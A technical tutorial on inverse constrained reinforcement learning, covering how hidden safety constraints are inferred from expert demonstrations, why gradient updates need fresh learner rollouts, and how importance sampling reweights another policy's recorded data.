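# Learning safety constraints in reinforcement learning from another policy's data

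## Constrained decision problems and the three sources of data

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase the total numerical reward it receives for its actions. A reward that describes the task well rarely describes everything the agent must avoid while doing it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) gives the example of a driving agent rewarded for short travel times. A human driver with the same aim would still obey traffic rules and look out for pedestrians, because people assume such limits without being told, but the agent is given only the reward.

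Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods infer these unstated limits from the behaviour of an expert who respects them. If the expert passes up reward that an unconstrained agent would have collected, a constraint probably prevented the expert from taking it. The inference therefore requires both recordings of the expert and samples of what a reward-seeking agent would do in the expert's place. The agent's samples are slow to produce, because someone has to train the agent, and dangerous to collect when the agent does what the constraint forbids. Researchers are therefore interested in substituting runs of an earlier version of the agent, operating logs, or a fixed dataset that somebody else recorded.

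### Policies, rollouts and visits

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, a distribution μ over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which rewards shrink for each step of delay. The next state depends on the current state and action alone, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A rollout (or trajectory) τ is one recorded run of states and actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as a product:

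p(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The factors π depend on the agent, and the factors P depend on the environment. Two policies in the same environment share every P, so data from one policy carry information about the other.

A cartoon in the paper by Anwar and colleagues shows two bridges, with a lion on the lower one. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge, while an agent trained in a simulator without the lion takes the lower. For a numerical version, suppose a traveller can cross a river by a low bridge of six planks, a high bridge, or a long detour. The traveller chooses a route only at the bank. After that, each route leads to the far side without branching, and every action has a deterministic outcome, so a policy consists of three probabilities, one for each route, and a rollout is one crossing.

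For many purposes the order of events in a rollout matters less than how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure records this:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one over an unlimited horizon. Multiplying each entry by its pair's reward, summing, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the policy's expected total reward. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) emphasises that this total is linear in the occupancy measure, and the same holds for any other quantity that accumulates step by step. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost. On the bridge, without discounting, a traveller who chooses the low route with probability 0.6 visits each of its six planks an average of 0.6 times per crossing.

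### Costs, budgets and the Lagrangian

A constrained Markov decision process, the framework of Altman, in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adds a cost function c(s, a), which here is never negative, and a budget d. Write R(π) for the expected discounted total of the reward under policy π, and C(π) for that of the cost. The problem is then

maximise R(π) over π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

When the budget is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the agent may incur cost as long as the expected total stays within the budget. A budget of zero makes the constraint hard, so the agent may never take a costly action. For example, if each plank of the low bridge costs 1, crossing it costs 6. A budget of 0.6 then allows the agent to use the low bridge on one crossing in ten, while a budget of 0 rules it out.

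A soft constraint limits only the mean cost, so individual episodes can far exceed the budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. They found the same pattern in trained agents on a simulated navigation task with that budget, where policies from one standard algorithm had a mean cost of 19 but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common formulations, including stricter ones that require the limit to hold with probability one in each episode or at each step. When the budget is zero, many of these formulations become equivalent, because non-negative costs can average zero only if they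 are zero with probability one.

Most algorithms turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises it and the multiplier λ that minimises it. In practice it alternates. It trains the policy on the reward r − λc, then raises λ if the policy overspends and lowers it if there is budget to spare. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that solving for the best price gives the same optimal value as the original problem, provided that rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). A hard constraint fails that proviso, since no policy can have a cost below zero. Anwar and colleagues, who want hard constraints, train with a very small positive budget instead.

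Even the right Lagrange multiplier does not always single out the right policy. In a two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, moving from left to right earns 1 but counts 1 against the constraint, staying on the left earns and counts nothing, and staying on the right earns 1 and counts 1 in the constraint's favour. If three in four starts are on the left and only the first step matters, the best permitted policy moves right from a third of its left starts. At the corresponding multiplier, λ = 1, moving right and staying on the left are worth the same, so a policy that always moves right scores as well as the best permitted one but breaks the constraint. ICRL methods usually add a bonus for randomness to the objective, which removes such ties.

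### Recovering the constraint

In ICRL the cost function is unknown. The learner has the MDP with its reward, a budget, and demonstrations from an expert who maximises that reward within the constraint. It must find a cost function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal within the budget. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) poses the hard-constraint version, in which the answer is a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Its example is a general model of driving that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. Demonstrations from a road where nobody exceeds 100 km/h would reveal that road's speed limit. A typical algorithm alternates between training a policy under the current guess of the constraint and updating the guess where that policy differs from the expert's.

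Inverse reinforcement learning is the older problem of recovering an unknown reward from behaviour. It could be used here to learn a penalty in place of a constraint, and on the original task the two may produce the same behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how they can differ in a new environment. In its example, the shortest path is worth 10 but runs through a forbidden state, and the expert always uses a second path worth 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state explains the expert's choice, because it reduces the value of the first path to 8.5. If the second path is worth only 8 in a new environment, the penalised agent goes back through the forbidden state, whereas an agent with a learned constraint still avoids it.

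Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, fits a map from states to actions without learning a reward or a constraint. Small errors lead the agent into states where it has no examples to copy. Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on the number of mistakes that grows with the square of the episode's length.

ICRL's sharper question requires a strong assumption, that the reward is known. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, so something has to be fixed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) counts it as a restriction, along with the usual assumption that all demonstrations come from a single type of expert. Both views seem right. Without a known reward, we can't tell what the expert gave up, but an error in the assumed reward will lead the method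 to infer a constraint that does not exist.

### Route probabilities

Real experts are not perfectly consistent, so the inference needs a model of how a reasonable but imperfect agent chooses. Nearly all of this literature borrows the one in Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over routes agree with the average features of the observed routes. The model picks the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most evenly spread, because any other would add a preference that the data do not support. The result is an exponential rule:

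p(τ) = exp(β · r(τ)) / Z

Here r(τ) is the total reward of the route, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all feasible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how closely the agent optimises. When β is zero, the agent chooses uniformly at random among the feasible routes, and as β grows, the agent approaches a perfect optimiser. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and when β is positive, a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

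There is some evidence that people behave roughly like this. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the route with the shortest expected time. The formula is exact for deterministic transitions but only approximate for random ones.

In the bridge example with β = 1, the exponentiated rewards of the low bridge, the high bridge and the detour might be 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10. Forbidding the low bridge removes its term and leaves a sum of 4.

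| Route | Exponentiated reward | Unconstrained learner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bridge (six planks) | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| High bridge | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Detour | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The constraint is detectable because it lowers Z. Closing the low bridge makes each of the expert's demonstrations 2.5 times as probable, whichever of the other two routes it took. Scobee and Sastry base their method on this effect. They look for the forbidden set that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without ruling out any demonstration.

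Anwar and colleagues add the policy's entropy to the Lagrangian, so the forward step gives the exponential rule with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. In the same model, the low bridge then has weight 6 · exp(−6λ). To meet the soft budget of 0.6, the multiplier λ must be about 0.43, which gives the three routes probabilities of 0.1, 0.675 and 0.225. As the budget shrinks towards zero, the required λ grows without limit, which illustrates the failure of Slater's condition at a budget of zero.

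### Whose data?

The data in such a problem can come from three policies. The expert's policy produced the demonstrations. The current learner is the policy trained in the latest forward step, and it changes whenever the guess about the constraint changes. The remaining data come from a behaviour policy, which might be an earlier learner or something unrelated. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) mentions human demonstrators and conventional controllers as possible sources. The target policy is the one we want to estimate something about, and in ICRL it is usually the current learner.

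Data are on-policy if the current policy generated them and off-policy if another policy did. The same data can switch from one to the other when the current policy changes. For example, crossings recorded while the traveller was unconstrained are on-policy while the learner's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Once those probabilities change to 0.1, 0.675 and 0.225, the recordings are off-policy and contain six times as many low crossings as the learner would now make.

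Offline learning is more restrictive than off-policy learning. In the standard off-policy setup that Levine and colleagues describe, each new policy adds its experience to a store called a replay buffer, and training draws on the whole store. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, which may come from an unknown behaviour policy, and allows no further interaction with the environment until training is over. Some authors call this "batch" learning, but that term can also describe algorithms that keep collecting new batches.

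By these definitions, expert demonstrations are always off-policy, since the expert is not the learner. This is true for every ICRL method, so it does not distinguish one from another. The demonstrations need no correction, because the algorithm uses them to estimate the expert's average behavior and they are sampled from the expert. The methods differ in where their comparison samples come from. The likelihood gradient, the usual rule for updating the constraint, requires rollouts of the current learner. Data from any other policy need either a correction, such as importance weights, or an argument that the mismatch does no harm.

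Collecting comparison samples can be risky even when the constraint is learned offline. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that the main earlier offline method takes two fixed datasets, one from the expert and one from policies that may have violated the constraint. Training involves no exploration, but someone had to run those policies beforehand. Their alternative learns a model of the dynamics near the demonstrations and uses it to generate higher-reward rollouts that no agent executes.

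## Why inferring a constraint calls for fresh samples, and what they cost

Most ICRL methods need rollouts of the current learner because of one term in the likelihood they maximise. Scobee and Sastry's method has the same term but computes it exactly, without sampling, so it is the easiest place to start.

### The most likely constraint

In the bridge example, closing the low route removes 0.6 of the probability, more than any other constraint that allows every demonstration. A single demonstration over the low bridge would prevent the method from inferring this constraint, so the method only works with demonstrations that contain no violations.

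If any set of state-action pairs could be a constraint, inference would always forbid every pair absent from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only constraints that forbid one state, one action or one labelled feature of the environment, and adding them one at a time. For each candidate, they compute the proportion of rollouts that violate it at least once. Average visit counts would be the wrong measure, because a constraint removes a rollout only once, however often the rollout enters the forbidden state. Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but after i rounds this greedy method is guaranteed to have removed at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This is 75% for two constraints and never less than about 63%.

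The search stops when the next constraint would barely improve the fit. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the demonstrations of log(observed frequency / modelled probability). With plenty of demonstrations on the bridge, closing the low route reduces the divergence from 0.92 to 0 and the search ends. With three demonstrations, there is a 42% chance that all use the high bridge. In that case, closing the low route leaves a divergence of 0.29, which closing the detour would remove. That improvement exceeds Scobee and Sastry's usual threshold of 0.1, so the method would wrongly close the detour too. In their grid-world tests, more demonstrations also meant fewer false constraints.

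They also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, with a reward learned from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method found the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, and it also marked three clear cells.

All of this requires known transitions and a state space small enough to enumerate. Every added constraint changes the route probabilities, so the method must recompute them each round. Economists have faced the same difficulty since 1987, when John Rust proposed estimating people's rewards by re-solving their whole decision problem for every candidate reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this approach as statistically right and says the difficulty is computational. When a state space is divided into a grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One of the simulated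 robots that Anwar and colleagues use has 18 state dimensions, so ten cells per dimension would make 10¹⁸ states.

### From a forbidden set to a classifier

Anwar and colleagues replace the forbidden set with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output between 0 and 1 is the probability that a state-action pair is allowed. A rollout is allowed only if every step is, so ζ(τ) is the product of ζ(s, a) over its steps. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

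ℒ(θ) = average over demonstrations of [β · r(τ) + log ζ(τ)] − log Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β · r(τ)) · ζ(τ) over all feasible rollouts.

To improve ζ, the algorithm needs the gradient of ℒ, meaning the direction in which to change θ. The reward does not depend on θ, so the first part contributes only the average of ∇ log ζ(τ) over the demonstrations. The normalising constant Z takes two more lines:

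∇ log Z = (1/Z) · Σ exp(β · r(τ)) · ∇ζ(τ)

= Σ [exp(β · r(τ)) · ζ(τ) / Z] · ∇ log ζ(τ)

The second line uses the identity ∇ζ = ζ · ∇ log ζ. The expression in square brackets is the probability of the rollout τ under the maximum-entropy policy for the current ζ. The sum is therefore an average over that policy's rollouts, and the full gradient is

∇ℒ = (average of ∇ log ζ over expert rollouts) − (average of ∇ log ζ over current-policy rollouts).

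The demonstrations remain valid when ζ changes, but the rollouts in the second average must come from a distribution that depends on ζ. After an update to ζ, a plain average over the old rollouts no longer estimates the gradient.

In practice, even fresh samples come from a policy that only approximates the one in the gradient. The derivation multiplies each rollout's weight by ζ, but Anwar and colleagues train their policy with a Lagrangian penalty on 1 − ζ. They also set the entropy bonus to zero in their experiments, although the exponential distribution depends on that bonus.

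Methods that do not start from a likelihood can also need fresh samples. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains the constraint directly as a classifier, choosing the cost function that maximises the learner's expected cost minus the expert's. The learner's expected cost is again an average over the current policy. Constrained inverse optimal control, an older method from control theory, avoids the need for these samples by checking whether a small change to the demonstration would have earned more reward. If so, something must have stopped the expert from making that change. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that this method typically assumes the dynamics are known and differentiable.

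### One update on the bridge

Suppose every step on every route has its own adjustable value of log ζ, starting at 0, so that ζ = 1 and nothing is forbidden. The log of a product is a sum, so the gradient for each step is the expert's average number of visits minus the learner's. This is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for each plank of the low bridge, 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 for the high bridge, and 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 for the detour. On the high bridge and the detour, ζ cannot rise because it is already at its maximum.

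With a step size of 0.1, log ζ falls to −0.06 on each plank. The low route has six planks, so its ζ is exp(−0.36), or about 0.70. This lowers the route's weight from 6 to 4.19, and the new learner takes the low route on 51% of crossings. The next gradient is −0.51 per plank.

| Updates | ζ per plank | ζ for the low route | Learner's share of low crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
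| 2 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

An algorithm that kept using the first batch of rollouts would compute a gradient of −0.6 every time. Here that would be harmless, and would even speed things up, because the true constraint is hard and ζ should keep falling. But suppose the expert had a soft budget of 0.6 and took the low bridge on one crossing in ten. The stale gradient would have the right sign at first, but it would stay at 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 after every update, so the algorithm would keep tightening the constraint long after the learner matched the expert. With fresh rollouts, the gradient would reach zero at that point.

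Fresh samples also become less informative as the guess improves. If the algorithm draws ten rollouts per update, after the tenth update about one batch in six contains no low crossing and so leaves ζ unchanged.

Every rollout that touches one of the six planks touches all of them, so they all receive the same gradient. The lion may be on the third plank, but we can't tell from the data which plank it is on.

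### Three nested loops

In each row of the table, the policy for the new ζ is already known. Finding that policy takes one division in the bridge example, but for a simulated robot it takes a run of constrained reinforcement learning, the forward step, which Anwar and colleagues call very time-consuming.

Liu and colleagues write the problem as three nested optimisations. The inner two adjust the policy and the multiplier λ, as in the Lagrangian method. Each time the outermost changes the cost function, the policy and multiplier are out of date. Implementations usually adjust these two together, but must still do so for long enough that the policy's rollouts are worth comparing with the expert's. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the loop over λ is unnecessary for many classes of cost function.

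Even without that loop, their experiments use a great deal of data. They trained each version of their method for 5 million environment steps per run, on five simulated robot tasks with five random seeds each, for a total of 125 million steps per version. A physical robot taking 20 actions a second would have to operate nonstop for almost three days to complete a single run. The tasks are also fairly simple, since most of their constraints just restrict the robot's horizontal position.

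Finding several constraints that explain the demonstrations, rather than one, multiplies the computation required. In *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe this as computationally intractable with the usual approach, because checking each candidate takes many rounds of policy updates. They instead train a generative model of trajectories once, from recorded data, and steer its output with each candidate constraint, so checking a candidate requires no further policy training.

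The remaining drawback is that the learner may act unsafely before it knows the constraint. In the bridge example, ten updates with ten rollouts each would send the traveller over the low bridge about 34 times in 100 crossings. That count excludes the crossings made while training the policies, which would usually be far more numerous. It also comes from a short run, and the learner is still using the low bridge on one crossing in six when the run ends.

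Some training schedules make early violations more likely. In the versions of their method that estimate future reward and future cost separately, Hugessen and colleagues train the policy without the cost estimate for the first 500,000 steps, a tenth of the run, because this improves learning. During those steps, the agent pursues reward with no constraint. This is harmless in their simulator but could be dangerous with a real vehicle.

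### A bound on the number of samples

Researchers may use more samples in their experiments than the problem requires. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved upper bounds on the number of samples needed by two algorithms that choose where to explore.

The first, called BEAR, counts how often it has tried each state-action pair and keeps a bound on the error in that pair's estimated cost. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the count. BEAR then trains a policy to maximize a reward equal to the error bound, and uses that policy to gather data. It repeats this until the largest remaining error is small enough.

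With S states and A actions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, BEAR reaches accuracy ε after at most

n = Õ( σ² · S · A / ((1 − γ)² · ε²) )

samples, where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors, including the dependence on δ. The accuracy ε refers to the expected total cost of the optimal policies, and the target is the whole set of cost functions consistent with the expert. The quantity σ is

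σ = γ · cₘₐₓ · (rₘₐₓ · (3 + γ)/g + 1 − γ) / (1 − γ)²,

or √2 · cₘₐₓ if that is larger. Here cₘₐₓ and rₘₐₓ are the largest possible cost and reward for one step. The number g measures how clear-cut the expert's choices are. For each state and action, take the change in total reward if the expert took that action once and then carried on as usual; g is the smallest such change that is not zero. When g is small, the algorithm needs many samples to establish whether the expert gave anything up.

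Halving ε quadruples the bound. The discount factor has a much larger effect: σ grows as 1/(1 − γ)² and enters squared, and the bound as a whole grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, a common value in robotics experiments, increases the bound roughly a millionfold if all else stays the same.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a known reward. The constraint must be hard, or it can be soft if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The most demanding assumption is that the agent observes an expert action in every state it visits. A fixed set of demonstrations does not provide this, since the agent will reach states that no expert visited, and an expert would have to be available to supply actions there.

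These are upper bounds for particular algorithms. Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, so a better method might need far fewer samples. Unlike the likelihood methods, these algorithms can explore with a policy other than the current learner, because they learn the transition probabilities and can compute from them what any policy would do. But this requires data on every state-action pair that matters, including the forbidden ones.

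The second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that might be optimal, meaning those with a high enough estimated reward and an estimated cost close enough to the minimum. Its bound is never worse than BEAR's, and it was the most sample-efficient of six exploration strategies in four small grid worlds. The cost limit does not make early exploration safe, because it initially allows a cost of up to 4/(1 − γ) above the minimum. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can exceed that limit.

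### When fresh samples are worth having

Most of these drawbacks are tolerable in a simulator, where breaking a constraint hurts no one. In Anwar and colleagues' cartoon, the simulator has to reproduce the river and the bridges but not the lion, since the learner infers that danger from the demonstrations. The main remaining drawback is computing time. The algorithm can reduce it by starting each forward step from the previous policy, as Anwar and colleagues do, because a small change to ζ usually changes the best policy only a little.

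Hugessen and colleagues worry that a network trained at first on the reward alone will adapt poorly after such a warm start, because the reward stays the same throughout training while the learned cost keeps changing. They tried resetting the network's last layer periodically. This did not help on its own and helped only slightly when combined with separate estimates of reward and cost, which suggests that the problem is minor, at least for their tasks.

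The best argument for fresh samples is that they show where the current guess at the constraint is wrong. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the expert takes a long route to the goal. The first learner heads straight for the goal, so the algorithm forbids a region on that path. The next learner finds a different shortcut, which the expert also avoided, and the algorithm forbids that too. Data from the first learner might not include the second shortcut, since an agent has little reason to try a second-best route while the best one is open.

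This argument depends on the simulator being accurate, particularly in the places the expert avoids, where its builders are likely to have the least data. Suppose there is no lion and the low bridge is merely slow, with a true weight of 1, but the simulator gives it a weight of 6. An unconstrained expert takes it on 20% of crossings and the simulated learner on 60%. The gradient is −0.4 per plank, so the algorithm lowers ζ until it has reduced the route's weight by a factor of six. This exactly corrects the simulator's error, but the algorithm records the correction as a safety constraint. More samples from the same simulator would only make the estimate of this false constraint more precise.

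Anwar and colleagues note that some systems, such as industrial plant controllers, have no adequate simulator, and they propose learning constraints from logs alone as future work. Zhao and colleagues also argue for working offline, because collecting data is expensive in robotics and education, dangerous in driving, and can be both in healthcare. A plant that has been running for years has plenty of recorded data, but all of it comes from whichever controllers were running the plant at the time.

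## Importance sampling: making one policy's data stand in for another's

A plant's old controllers will have produced some rollouts more often, and others less often, than a new policy would. Importance sampling corrects the proportions by giving each recorded rollout more or less weight. The technique dates from the 1940s, and *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) brought it to reinforcement learning.

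### The weight

Let b be the behaviour policy and π the target policy, and write p_b(τ) and p_π(τ) for the probabilities they give to a rollout τ. The importance weight is

w(τ) = p_π(τ) / p_b(τ).

Suppose we want the target policy's average of some quantity f(τ), such as the total cost of a rollout. If we multiply f by the weight and average over the behaviour policy's rollouts, we get

Σ p_b(τ) · w(τ) · f(τ) = Σ p_b(τ) · [p_π(τ) / p_b(τ)] · f(τ) = Σ p_π(τ) · f(τ),

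which is the average we wanted. The weighted estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average however few recordings there are. Rowland, Borsa and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning*, point out that f can be any function of the rollout. The gradient term ∇ log ζ(τ) from constraint inference qualifies as well as a reward does.

The proof requires coverage, because p_b(τ) cancels only where it is above zero. If the target policy can produce a rollout that the behaviour policy never produces, the sum on the left omits it. Coverage holds if, in every state, the behaviour policy gives some probability to each action the target policy might take. The proof also assumes that π is fixed in advance. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the estimate can be biased if π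 is computed from the same recordings, and they use separate data to compute π and to evaluate it.

Calculating the weight does not require a model of the environment. The starting and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel and leave only the action probabilities:

w(τ) = [μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · …] / [μ(s₀) · b(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · …] = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

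In the bridge example, suppose the recordings come from the unconstrained learner, with route probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is the learner with the soft budget, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.675 and 0.225. A low crossing has weight 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, and each of the other routes has weight 2.25. The average weight is 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 1, as it must be whenever coverage holds (take f = 1 in the proof). The expert's recordings cannot be reweighted to match the unconstrained learner, because they contain no low crossings. Their weights are all 0.4, so the average falls short of 1 by 0.6, the unconstrained learner's probability of a low crossing.

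### Ordinary and self-normalised weights

The ordinary estimator divides the weighted total by the number of rollouts N, while the self-normalised estimator divides it by the sum of the weights:

ordinary: (1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢ · f(τᵢ)

self-normalised: Σᵢ wᵢ · f(τᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose ten recorded crossings consist of five low, four high and one detour. With ordinary weights, the estimated shares under the target policy are 0.083, 0.9 and 0.225, which add up to 1.21. With self-normalised weights, they are 0.07, 0.74 and 0.19, which add up to one. Self-normalising introduces some bias in small samples because the denominator is random too, but the bias vanishes as the data grow. A single huge weight also distorts the estimate less, since it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The estimate can never exceed the largest value of f in the data.

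Precup and colleagues compared estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The target policy took the first action 80% of the time. The behaviour policy either took both actions equally often or reversed the target's probabilities. In both cases, estimates using ordinary weights converged slowly and erratically, while those using self-normalised weights did much better.

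### Effective sample size and the horizon

The effective sample size is the number of rollouts from the target policy itself that would give about the same accuracy as the N weighted ones. Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization*, give the usual definition, which they credit to Kong in 1992:

effective sample size = N / (average of w² under the behaviour policy)

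If the two policies are the same, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is N. For the bridge recordings above, the average squared weight is 2.04, so 100 old crossings are worth about 49 new ones.

The bridge involves only one decision. With many decisions the ratios multiply, and so do their average squares. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5 at every step, and the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared ratio is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. After T independent steps, the average squared weight is 1.04^T.

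| Steps | Average squared weight | Effective sample size from 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 962 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 676 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 200 | 2,551 | 0.4 |

At 100 steps the effective sample size is only 2% of the data, although the policies barely differ at any one step. Just over half of the target policy's rollouts take the first action at least 60 times, but only about 3% of the recorded rollouts do. Each of those recorded rollouts has a weight of at least 7.5, while one that takes each action 50 times has a weight of 0.13. The policies differed more in the experiments by Precup and colleagues, where the average squared ratio per step was 1.36 for the even behaviour policy and 3.25 for the reversed one. Over ten steps, these averages grow to 22 and about 130,000.

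In practice, people estimate the effective sample size from the recorded weights, as (Σw)² / Σw². This estimate can be far too high when the rare, heavily weighted rollouts are missing from the data, because the remaining weights look even. The expert's bridge recordings are an extreme case: all their weights are 0.4, so the formula gives a full effective sample size for data that lack 60% of the target's crossings. Self-normalising also hides the problem, because it rescales the weights to sum to one. A useful check is therefore whether the raw weights average about 1.

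### Fewer ratios, smaller ratios, or a model

The per-decision estimator uses the fact that an action cannot affect costs that came before it. It weights the cost at step t by the ratios up to that step and ignores the later ones:

(1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ · wᵢ,₀:ₜ · c(sᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ)

Here wᵢ,₀:ₜ is the product of the first t + 1 ratios in rollout i. The estimate remains unbiased, and Rowland and colleagues prove that no single term has more variance than its counterpart in the ordinary estimator. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) finds that the whole sum can still have more. Suppose an agent always earns 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second. The ordinary estimator multiplies a total of zero by some weight, so it is always exactly right. The per-decision estimator gives the two steps different weights,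 so they no longer cancel. Late costs are also still multiplied by nearly the full product of ratios, and the method doesn't help with functions of the whole rollout that can't be broken down into steps.

Clipping replaces each weight w with min(w, k) for some cap k. This limits the variance but introduces a bias that more data does not remove. Suppose the recordings come from the learner with the soft budget and the target is the unconstrained learner. Low crossings then have weight 6, and a cap of 2 lowers their estimated share from 0.6 to 0.2. Clipping therefore underestimates behaviour that is much more common under the target than in the data, which in safety work may be the dangerous behaviour. *Trajectory-Aware Eligibility Traces* (2023) lists several methods that reduce the ratios more gently, step by step. One of them, Retrace, applies the reduced ratios only to corrections of a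 running value estimate, so learning still converges to the correct values.

The doubly robust estimator adds a model. Let Q̂(s, a) be a prediction of the target policy's total future cost after taking action a in state s, and let V̂(s) be its average over the target's actions. Working backwards from the end of a rollout, with D = 0 after the last step, the estimator computes

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ · (cₜ + γ · Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

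where wₜ is the ratio for step t alone and cₜ is the recorded cost. The estimate is the average of D₀ over the rollouts. The weights now multiply only the model's errors, so a good model leaves them little to magnify. A bad model does not bias the estimate if the weights are correct and the model comes from separate data. When the weights are estimates too, it is enough for either the weights or the model to converge to the truth, which explains the name.

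Jiang and Li, who extended this estimator from single decisions to sequences, tested it on Mountain Car, a simulated driving task with 100 steps per rollout, using data from a policy that acted at random. The doubly robust estimator beat both per-decision weighting and its self-normalised version for all four target policies. On a simulated sailing task, the self-normalised version matched it in two cases out of four. Jiang and Li also proved a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator for problems in which no two histories lead to the same state. The bound is a sum of terms that each contain the squared weight up to some step, multiplied by the randomness of the next state. Even with a perfect model, the doubly robust estimator can only reach this bound. In a random environment, reweighting long rollouts therefore still gives high-variance estimates unless we know more about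 how the states are connected. One way to use such knowledge is to replace the product of weights with a ratio of occupancies, but that ratio is also unknown.

Data from several old policies can also help. Metelli and colleagues treat the pool as a sample from one mixed policy and use the weight

w(τ) = p_π(τ) / Σₖ (Nₖ/N) · pₖ(τ),

where Nₖ of the N rollouts come from policy k. A rollout then gets a large weight only if it was rare under all the old policies together. On the bridge, suppose half the recordings come from the unconstrained learner and half from a cautious policy that never uses the low route and chooses the others with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. For the target with the soft budget, the effective sample size rises from 49% to 84%. The cautious recordings alone would fail the coverage condition, but only the pool needs to satisfy it.

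### When the behaviour policy is unknown

Logs often record what an operator did without the probability of doing it. In that case, one can estimate b from the logs, for instance by counting how often each action follows each state. Surprisingly, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimated probabilities often give more accurate results than the true ones, provided they come from the same data as the final estimate.

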